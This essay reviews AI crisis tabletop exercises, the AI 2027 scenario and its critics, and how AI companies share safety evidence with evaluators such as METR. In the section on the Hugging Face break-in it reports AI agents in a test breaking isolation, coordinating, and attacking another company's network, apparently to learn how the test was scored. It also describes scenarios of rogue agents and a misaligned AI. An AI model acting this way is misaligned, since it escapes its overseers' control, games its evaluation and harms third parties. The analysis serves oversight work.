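In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems everywhere and taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

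The players' responses depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks. The government could hardly act against China and seek its help at the same time. All four groups discussed who was responsible. Players also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

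This is a good finding. It doesn't depend on the attack being likely, and anyone can follow the reasoning.

A less prominent finding shows why it helps to run an exercise several times. In the second turn, every group recommended working closely with companies, allies and civil society, but only one pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and internet networks they would need for this. If each group has a one in four chance of noticing such a problem, at least one of four groups will notice it about 68% of the time. The report's summary attributes the wish for secure communications to "many participants", and only the detailed list shows that the problem with the networks came up in a single run.

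The report also includes a table of who played.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government. Junior analysts may well know more about AI than a former deputy secretary, but their decisions are a poor guide to how a deputy secretary would behave in a crisis. Smith and colleagues often say how many runs a point came up in, but not which ones. For example, two groups discussed how the public would react, but readers can't tell whether the officials' group was one of them. Adding the run numbers would have fixed this without identifying anyone.

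The designers had written both turns in advance, so a group that had decided to confront China got the same second turn as a group that hadn't. The exercise could therefore show which capabilities players wanted, such as a way to shut down particular machines, but not whether those capabilities would have worked. Smith and colleagues plan to test this by giving players some of them in later runs.

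They summarise the scenario without printing the full briefings or the options that the players' imaginary staff offered them. Those options could matter a great deal, because if the staff never suggested, say, asking AI companies to suspend their own agents, it would mean very little that few players proposed it.

RAND discloses its donors, who include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, all well-known funders of work on AI risk, and says that donors have no influence over the findings. Smith and colleagues also say that they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control", so the exercise isn't evidence that loss of control is likely. The two reviewers they thank were their own colleagues, which is better than no review but isn't outside scrutiny.

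### Leaving out the biology

Publishing a scenario about an AI-made virus is riskier than publishing one about robots. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of a virus scenario, with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, a pandemic follows, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

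The public summary doesn't name a virus or describe how it was made. The omission matters little to policy readers, because the players' top priority was better surveillance and early warning of outbreaks, which would help against many diseases.

But the players also had to judge whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer", which depends on the biology. If the scenario assumed that an AI could take an amateur most of the way to a working pathogen, that assumption largely determined the answer. Scientists could dispute Dark Winter's infection rate because its designers had published it, but nobody can do the same for the virus in Viral Uplift from the summary alone. RAND could let a few outside biologists check the technical assumptions in confidence and publish their verdict without the details.

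NTI (2025) also published a report on an exercise about AI and the life sciences that it held with the Munich Security Conference. The exercise was the fifth in a series that included the monkeypox scenario.

### What China could read into the reports

A Chinese official who reads RAND's reports will find American players discussing how to pre-empt China near Taiwan. In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, players also favoured an aggressive response to China. Chinese state media will use this kind of material, as the Global Times column on the CSIS game showed.

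Still, the Robot Insurgency report is probably more reassuring than a rumour about the exercise would be. It shows that players in all four runs wanted a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, which an official in Beijing might welcome. Its table of participants shows that two-thirds of the players were analysts, which makes the exercise harder to mistake for a war plan. A leak saying only that former senior officials had discussed pre-empting China around Taiwan would be accurate but much more alarming.

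The report does reveal that the United States might blame China for something an AI did. Somebody who wanted to start a war between the two countries could exploit this weakness. But false blame is a very old tactic, and China has good reason to know of the risk because it would be the one under attack.

### Officials in Europe and Canada

The finance ministry's payment exercise failed because everyone assumed that an AI company could always cut criminals off. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France that challenged this assumption. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

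In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had some power over FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so the officials lost most of their leverage.

The design was simple and sensible. Halfway through, the organisers removed the assumption that the easy answer depended on, so the players had to reconsider. The finance ministry could have done the same with one extra page.

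In the scenario, the players' own government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, so acting against the developer would mean admitting that the government's oversight had failed. The officials also found that they had no trustworthy way to assess the model independently and had to rely on what the developer told them. They debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards wanted agreed thresholds for deciding this.

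Shamir and colleagues name the three countries but don't attribute these difficulties to any one of them. This protects the officials, but a German legislator would probably want to know whether Germany has such thresholds. The summary also gives the number of main issues as six but lists seven.

Canadian officials' own views are harder to identify. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a day-long workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part under the Chatham House Rule, including security and intelligence officials, researchers and people from the AI industry. They considered five scenarios for 2030, ranging from a halt in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control.

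Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the scenarios and a summary of the discussion in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026). Their overarching finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This may be right, but the workshop is weak evidence for it, because the participants had spent the day discussing such futures and the finding was close to the workshop's premise.

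The recommendations are bolder. One is that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk to the world tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota credit the participants with raising it. This would be much more remarkable coming from a Canadian intelligence official than from an academic, but the Chatham House Rule prevents readers from finding out who raised it.

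The authors also revised the material after the workshop. The published scenarios refer to the state of AI in 2026 and cite work from that year, which the participants could not have seen. Including the original background paper as an appendix would have let readers check what the participants were responding to.

### What the companies keep private

The AI companies have disclosed far less about their own exercises. Curi reports that the planning involves looking for worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, and want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe.

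The table compares what the public can learn about these exercises with what is available for four of the published ones.

| Layer | Intelligence Rising | Robot Insurgency | European sessions | Canadian workshop | AI companies' exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Types of group, by number of games | Seniority, for each run | Countries and rough numbers | Rough numbers and professions | "Top executives" at two named companies and others |
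| Scenario | Main features | Summary of both turns | Summary of both turns | All five, after revision | The general type of event |
| Rules and adjudication | Outline, with much left to the facilitator | Two fixed turns | Two fixed turns | None needed for a discussion | Nothing |
| Players' decisions | Patterns across games | Patterns across runs | Main difficulties | Summary of the discussion | Nothing |
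| Findings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few assumptions |

The last column can't show whether the companies' exercises are good. One of the assumptions is encouraging because it shows the planners know that people can already download capable models and misuse them. The planners would have caught the flaw in the payment exercise. Closed groups can be well informed about their own field, and AI companies certainly should be.

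The political assumptions are more doubtful. The planners expect Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly, and think an ageing Congress could struggle to cope. AI executives have no special expertise in how Congress behaves, and they have an obvious interest in believing it needs their help. If a company ran this scenario only with its own staff, perhaps nobody would have objected. A former congressional aide from each party could probably improve it quickly.

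Even less is public about exercises that governments run alone. The Canadian and European sessions are known because a research organisation helped to run them and wanted to publish. The published exercises are probably not a fair sample, because they come from organisations that exist partly to publish and from officials willing to work with them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a paper from the American defence contractor Booz Allen, describes an AI model escaping its test environment and breaking into another company's working network. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined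 the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Smith and colleagues had published Robot Insurgency nine months earlier, on 22 October 2025. It featured large numbers of AI agents that nobody controlled, breaking into computer systems for unknown reasons. RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead, and the first run took place in spring 2025, so by that rule July 2026 was about the right time. (The scenario's own timeline puts the attack slightly earlier, in late 2025 or early 2026.)

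RAND's loss-of-control scenario resembled the news more closely than most exercises do, but that isn't strong evidence of foresight. Smith and colleagues chose loss of control because people already discussed it regularly as a national security risk, much as the organisers of Event 201 chose a coronavirus. RAND also had eight other scenarios, and if one of those had resembled the news instead, people would be talking about that one. Treating the match as foresight would be as unfair as marking Viral Uplift down for every month in which no AI-made virus escapes.

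The details match much less closely. Robot Insurgency began with deaths in Los Angeles and attacks on power and water. The real incident began inside a company's test, and the agents targeted another AI company. The people running the test were best placed to prevent the incident, but nobody in Robot Insurgency played them. Taking part in the exercise would have prepared an official better for the incident's aftermath than for the way it started.

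Some players in Intelligence Rising run AI companies, but the hacking in the storylines its facilitators listed is mostly states and companies spying on one another. The Canadian scenarios include a rogue AI only as a superintelligence, which the report describes as an AI more capable than all of humanity combined. In the scenario with advanced AI that falls short of AGI, users can mostly control it. OpenAI's agents were nowhere near superintelligent by that standard, but they still got out of control. All three exercises seem to have missed the fairly mundane possibility that ordinary test conditions would give a large group of agents a reason to misbehave together.

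A recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, which Curi describes, resembles the European sessions more closely. It included reported breaches at two banks. According to the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, a hacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek, to steal data on tens of thousands of customers, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercise faced roughly the same crisis, with an attacker who could switch between models from different countries. Criminals were already using AI when the organisers wrote that scenario, though, so they were describing a trend more than predicting an event.

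The players in Robot Insurgency wanted a way to find out quickly whether an AI's attack was accidental or deliberate, and what the AI was trying to do. These turned out to be the right questions about the break-in, and few people would have guessed METR's answer to the second. The players had imagined the government doing this analysis, perhaps with help from AI companies, and their listed priorities did not include giving independent organisations access. After the break-in, the most detailed public answer came from such an organisation.

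### Who acted on the findings

Girven writes that the exercises can help government agencies test their assumptions and find blind spots. RAND says on its web pages that its games prepare policymakers for disruption and "empower stakeholders". These are the organisers' own claims, and none of these pages gives an example of a decision that changed as a result.

The exercises' participants are easier to document. The European sessions involved between 45 and 60 senior officials, and current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in Robot Insurgency. On 21 July 2026, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played the American side in a cyber crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 known Chinese operations played the Chinese side. The agent could learn only from operations that somebody had detected,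 so it may have been easier to catch than real Chinese operators.

Reaching people like these gives an exercise a chance to influence them, but doesn't show that they did anything differently. After Exercise Cygnus, Theresa May's ministers discussed pandemic flu and agreed on sensible steps, but their officials left those steps out of the plan. To show influence, an organiser would need something like a dated budget request or a new procedure that cites the exercise, and ideally a record of what the officials had planned beforehand. Governments rarely publish such records, so the exercises may have had more effect than outsiders can see.

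The clearest published example of a change of mind comes from three facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who say they came to accept the idea of China winning the AI race more readily, provided an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They had played the game dozens of times, so their experience may not reflect that of most players, who play once. They have also evaluated the game's effect on its players, and said in 2024 that they would publish the results in a separate paper.

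The companies' exercises may have more influence than any of these, because their organisers are preparing proposals for a time when Congress will be in a hurry. In October 2026, many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major AI incident within six to 12 months. If a company brings Congress a draft law after such an incident, legislators will have little time to work out where the draft came from. They could at least ask whether the company tested it in an exercise, what the scenario assumed, and who played Congress.

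## AI 2027 and its public critics

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a written scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Month by month, OpenBrain's AIs take over its research, until they surpass people at everything in December 2027. In one of the story's two endings, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI kills everyone. In the other, it slows down and people survive. The code for *AI 2027* is public, so anyone can read what it assumed.

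Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote the content of *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland and two colleagues, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned it into a readable story. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They say they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The group's *About Us* page instead cites "more than a dozen" exercises and hundreds of reviewers. It names about 80 of the reviewers, including Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about rapid AI progress.

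In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the authors chose the outcomes they thought most likely for the main points, such as whether the AI would be misaligned. They then filled in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. It would therefore be unfair to mark the scenario down for every wrong detail, but readers can't always tell which parts were meant as forecasts.

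The group also published five research supplements and the code for its timelines model, which estimates when AI will be able to take over coding.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of its main criticisms was of an assumption about how fast AI improves.

The model measures progress by METR's "time horizon". An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters estimated that the horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025 and expected it to double in the next 4.5 months. They then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, able to do the best human coders' work faster and cheaply. Lifland chose ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

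The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth, with every doubling taking 4.5 months. They gave about the same probability to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and the third about 3.6.

These times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. After *n* doublings, 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months have passed, which is always less than 45. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months and reaches an infinite horizon around the end of 2028. The table shows the effect on the forecast before the model's other adjustments, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

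| Time horizon | Doublings needed | Months at a steady 4.5 per doubling | Months if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's threshold) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland's threshold) | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 103 | 41 |
| 1 million years | 33 | 148 | 44 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 |

Lifland's stricter threshold delays the superhuman coder by more than two years on the steady curve but by only eight months on the faster one. The starting point also has little effect on the simulation's most likely date. When a Reddit user credited by titotal changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, that date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

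The 45 months depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%. The forecasters varied the first doubling time, mostly between 2.5 and 9 months, but used exactly 10% in every simulation and gave no particular reason for it. At 5%, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 15% after 30.

The problem was that the data couldn't show which curve was right. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. The infinity itself was not a problem, because the forecasters used the curve only up to their thresholds.

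### What only the code could show

The write-up described the 10% rule in words, so a careful reader could have worked out the 45 months without the code. Another of titotal's discoveries, about a second model that the forecasters preferred, did require the code. This model was supposed to begin by estimating when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. In the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to past scores and got a date between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal found nothing in the code that used this curve. Each forecaster had typed in a range instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

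The critic titotal first called this a falsehood. Publication exposed that mistake too, because titotal later found the typed-in ranges in one of the write-up's tables and apologised, while maintaining that the text was misleading.

More than 100 people commented before publication, but these problems remained. Some had seen only parts of the text, and it isn't clear how many had looked at the code. As in the reviewer model, having many commenters helped little. Even running the code didn't always reveal the problems. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had tried the code earlier and switched off the faster curve because it looked suspicious, but missed how strange it was.

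### What the authors changed and what they defended

Lifland replied under titotal's critique on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, and awarded titotal $500. They made several concessions:

- They dropped one argument for the faster curve, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. If anything, this suggested that progress had been slower than it looked.
- They apologised for a widely shared graph that didn't come from the model. Its caption said each doubling got 15% easier, when the model used 10%.
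- They promised to explain that the RE-Bench dates included their own judgement, and that even the "exponential" forecast sped up once AI began helping with research.

Lifland had also put a revised model on the website without announcing it, shortly before the critique appeared. That model already treated the 10% as uncertain.

The forecasters defended the faster curve itself. Lifland thought that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks was probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal answered that on the model's central settings, an AI would go from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks. AI's help with research couldn't explain this speed, because the model counted that help separately. The objection is strong at the far end of the curve but weaker for tasks shorter than ten years, the range the forecasters used.

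Kokotajlo and Lifland also stood by their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. The critique doesn't refute that. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted the data, with arrival dates for superhuman coders ranging from mid-2026 to never.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's work but criticized it for sometimes demanding too close a match with past data. Davies argued in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* that the scenario repeatedly cites reports that don't support its predictions, a charge anyone can test by following the citations.

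### Forecasts that moved both ways

Lifland first replied that the critique wouldn't significantly change the authors' overall forecast. He later crossed that out and wrote that it plausibly might. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that in July 2025 his median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

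The table gives the dates by which each man thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The last row is less precise because the group said only that the milestone would probably arrive sometime in 2027.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
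| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Neither man's median forecast was 2027, even at publication. The AI Futures Project chose that year because it seemed the single most likely one, and added a note in November 2025 to make this clearer. Several newspapers nevertheless reported that the group had been confident about 2027 and then backed down.

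Forecasts began to shorten again in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, brought it forward to November 2027. They also admitted that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including the disagreement over how fast the curve should bend, and now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

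The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of this happening by November.

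The corrected model was also far off, in the opposite direction. titotal showed that the original reasons for expecting superhuman coders in 2027 were weak, but the date may still be about right. The new forecast doesn't show that the 10% rule was sound, because it rests mainly on evidence that didn't exist in 2025.

Critics responded faster this time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions within eight days, including those of many sceptics. Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings but then had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he argued that faster AI research at one company is not evidence that AI will soon match experts in every field, because a shortage of data from those fields might hold it back. He also thought computing power for experiments probably explained some of the acceleration.

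### The authors mark their own work

Readers can check the scenario against events because it contains dated numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best mid-2025 score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their overall estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

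These figures depend on choices the authors made. In February they averaged over categories of prediction and got between 58% and 66%. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. In August they left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They disclosed all this and published their February gradings in a spreadsheet, so readers can redo the calculations.

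Anyone who used the faulty graph to grade the forecast would also have thought it was failing on a measure where it was on track. METR's coding horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the actual model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph.

AI 2027 was unusual in predicting somewhat faster progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had mostly expected too little.

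### Readers in Washington and the fear of a race

AI 2027 reached far more people than most think-tank reports do. According to the group, as quoted by titotal, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. titotal had also seen people base life decisions on the model.

There is less evidence that AI 2027 influenced officials. A video transcribed as Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview* includes a clip of a politician in Washington who was worried about AI and had "actually read the paper". Defence readers have since seen similar forecasts. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, November 2026), published in Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Neither source shows that a government changed a policy because of AI 2027.

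Critics also fear that vivid scenarios will encourage the race they warn about, a separate worry from the one about AI stories in training data. An official who takes such a scenario seriously could believe the parts about the imminent prize and the Chinese rival but ignore the ending in which everyone dies. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise who believed in a first-mover advantage reacted in roughly that way.

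In "China Wakes Up", the mid-2026 chapter of AI 2027, China nationalises its AI research and starts gathering its computing power at a single site, while some party members discuss invading Taiwan. An American official who believed this in the summer of 2026 would have had a good reason to race China. But by August, Lifland and colleagues had concluded that it had apparently not happened, and called the section "more of a miss".

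The AI Futures Project answers that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal was to predict accurately. The group has since stated what it does recommend, and in November Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Before AI 2027 appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so the race also had other causes. The objection is still reasonable, because the authors' intentions don't determine what readers do. Researchers could test it by asking officials about their preferred policies before and after they read the scenario, but nobody seems to have done so.

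### The exercises behind the scenario

The group's tabletop exercises have received far less scrutiny. The AI Futures Project says it has run more than 30, each lasting four hours with 8 to 14 players. Participants have included researchers at the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

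Most runs end with superintelligence, and all of them include cyberattacks. Taiwan is "sometimes" invaded, and in "a few cases" there is a third world war. In its description, the group gives no counts and doesn't explain who decides whether the AI in a particular run is misaligned, or how. That decision could determine the ending, just as the 10% determined the date. The facilitator makes a similar decision in Intelligence Rising, but its organisers at least published a study of their games, including the study's weaknesses.

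The exercises helped to shape AI 2027, but their starting point comes from the scenario. Thirty groups that begin with a superhuman coder and a theft by China can't provide independent evidence that either will happen. If the organizers published what the players did and what the referee decided, the exercises could provide evidence about how people would respond. Outsiders can ask to run the exercise themselves, which would let them test the rules but not check the earlier runs.

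### Why this case is unusual

AI 2027 is only one case, and its authors invited criticism more actively than most. They offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. They also helped check titotal's critique for mistakes. A government department might well have treated the same critique as an attack.

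The scenario's fame also explains much of the scrutiny. titotal had been content to ignore it and wait for its predictions to fail, but wrote a critique because it kept spreading. A video about it had already drawn millions of views, and most of its viewers were never going to read a critique almost as long as the original write-up. A scenario with 500 readers would do less damage if it were wrong, but it probably wouldn't attract a physicist willing to spend weeks of spare time on its code, so its authors would have to find such a reviewer themselves, preferably before publication.

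## Ways of disclosing part of an exercise

Governments can publish parts of a crisis exercise, though few would open one to critics as fully as the AI Futures Project opened AI 2027. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published parts of the federal government's first AI exercise with private companies.

### A scenario for anyone to use

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 people spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia working through a simulated cyberattack on an AI system. They came from American and foreign government bodies and from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon. CISA didn't initially tell the public what the scenario was, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* calls standard practice for a tabletop exercise.

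By 18 June CISA had published the scenario document. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice to American water utilities, lists the document's contents: three modules, the events the facilitator introduces in each, questions for discussion, and the outcomes the organisers wanted from that discussion. The desired outcomes are unusually useful to a critic, because a finding the organisers hoped for in advance deserves more suspicion than one that surprised them.

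The players' remarks stayed mostly private, but one participant published his opinions without attributing anything to anyone else. In *Thoughts*, Lucas praised the exercise and said CISA should run more, but he found "information sharing", which appeared in three of the four stated objectives, too broad a problem to be useful. He suspected that companies already had ways to share information but didn't because the risks seemed to outweigh the benefits. Such a group can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. If he is right, the exercise focused partly on the wrong question, and a summary of its findings might not have shown this.

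CISA held a second exercise later in 2024 and used both to write its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which came out in January 2025. There is little evidence that the playbook has influenced anyone. WaterISAC encouraged its members to try the scenario, and Virginia Fusion Center's *CISA Launches Playbook To Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration* reported the playbook's release. These are signs that people circulated the material, but not that they used it. CISA could find out more by asking anyone who runs the scenario to send back a page about what happened.

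This scenario was fairly easy to publish because it was about how organisations communicate during an attack. Exercises with more dangerous contents need other methods.

### Delay, redaction and independent opponents

Delaying publication suits a temporary hazard, such as an unrepaired flaw in the banks' software. But if the promise is to publish only after the repair, a bank can avoid publication by never fixing the flaw. A better promise would be to publish after the repair or after a year, whichever comes first, and to remove any details that are still dangerous if the flaw is unrepaired by then. Van Riper's report on Millennium Challenge had no such deadline and took 22 years to come out.

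Redaction works when the dangerous part can be separated from the reasoning. It worked badly for Proud Prophet because the Pentagon blacked out the findings. Readers can handle redactions much better if someone tells them how much the missing text matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. An exercise report could include a similar statement for each finding with almost no extra work.

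An outsider can also review the redactions. When Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, it gave the unredacted version to METR, whose reviewers assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether they agreed with its stated reasons (METR, 2026).

Sometimes organisers can publish the method and leave out the dangerous specifics, as RAND did with the virus in Viral Uplift. Findings that depend on those specifics still need a confidential check.

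An independent opposing team can find mistakes during play, before anyone has to decide what to publish, but it must be free to reject the designers' assumptions. In the finance ministry's payment exercise, a team that chose its own tools would probably have downloaded a model. Van Riper's team chose its own tactics, but the referees overruled it. The leader of such a team should therefore also have the right to write a separate report with its own release date.

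### What AI companies have agreed with outside assessors

In autumn 2026 two AI companies began showing outsiders much more of their private safety work. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

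According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions within set categories, and it decides what falls into them.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask these organisations to make redactions or delay publication. The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and in Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

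| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | A handful of models and selected evaluations, for six weeks | Limited by agreed rules, for four months |
| What the company may keep out | Sensitive material in set categories | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
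| What the assessor may say about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but points out that they provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had pledged in September. Transluce says its own access also falls short of that level.

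These agreements all concern the companies' safety work on their models. Extending them to crisis exercises is only a proposal, and some terms would work badly there. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A tabletop exercise consists almost entirely of people talking, so the same clause would let a sponsor block most of the report.

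### What METR could and couldn't tell the public

The OpenAI assessments have barely started, so the best evidence comes from METR's work at Anthropic, which has already produced a correction that required access to private information. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

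METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish that finding.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, METR couldn't publish most of the reasons for its wider conclusions. The stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions,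 White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give them the missing information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

How much this matters depends on how far readers can rely on METR's judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for them to do so. Auditors have no settled methods to apply, so other researchers need to see the evidence. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra's argument applies at least as well to exercises, which have no agreed grading method either.

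Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because its staff have social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. METR had disclosed the ties itself. The November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote, suggest that METR is independent enough to publish an unwelcome finding, but they don't change Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority. Anthropic has said it will propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including their funding and independence.

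Each extra reviewer gives attackers another target. METR's staff use codenames for unreleased models and sort information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Even so, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that spring. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, they tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it considered both near misses.

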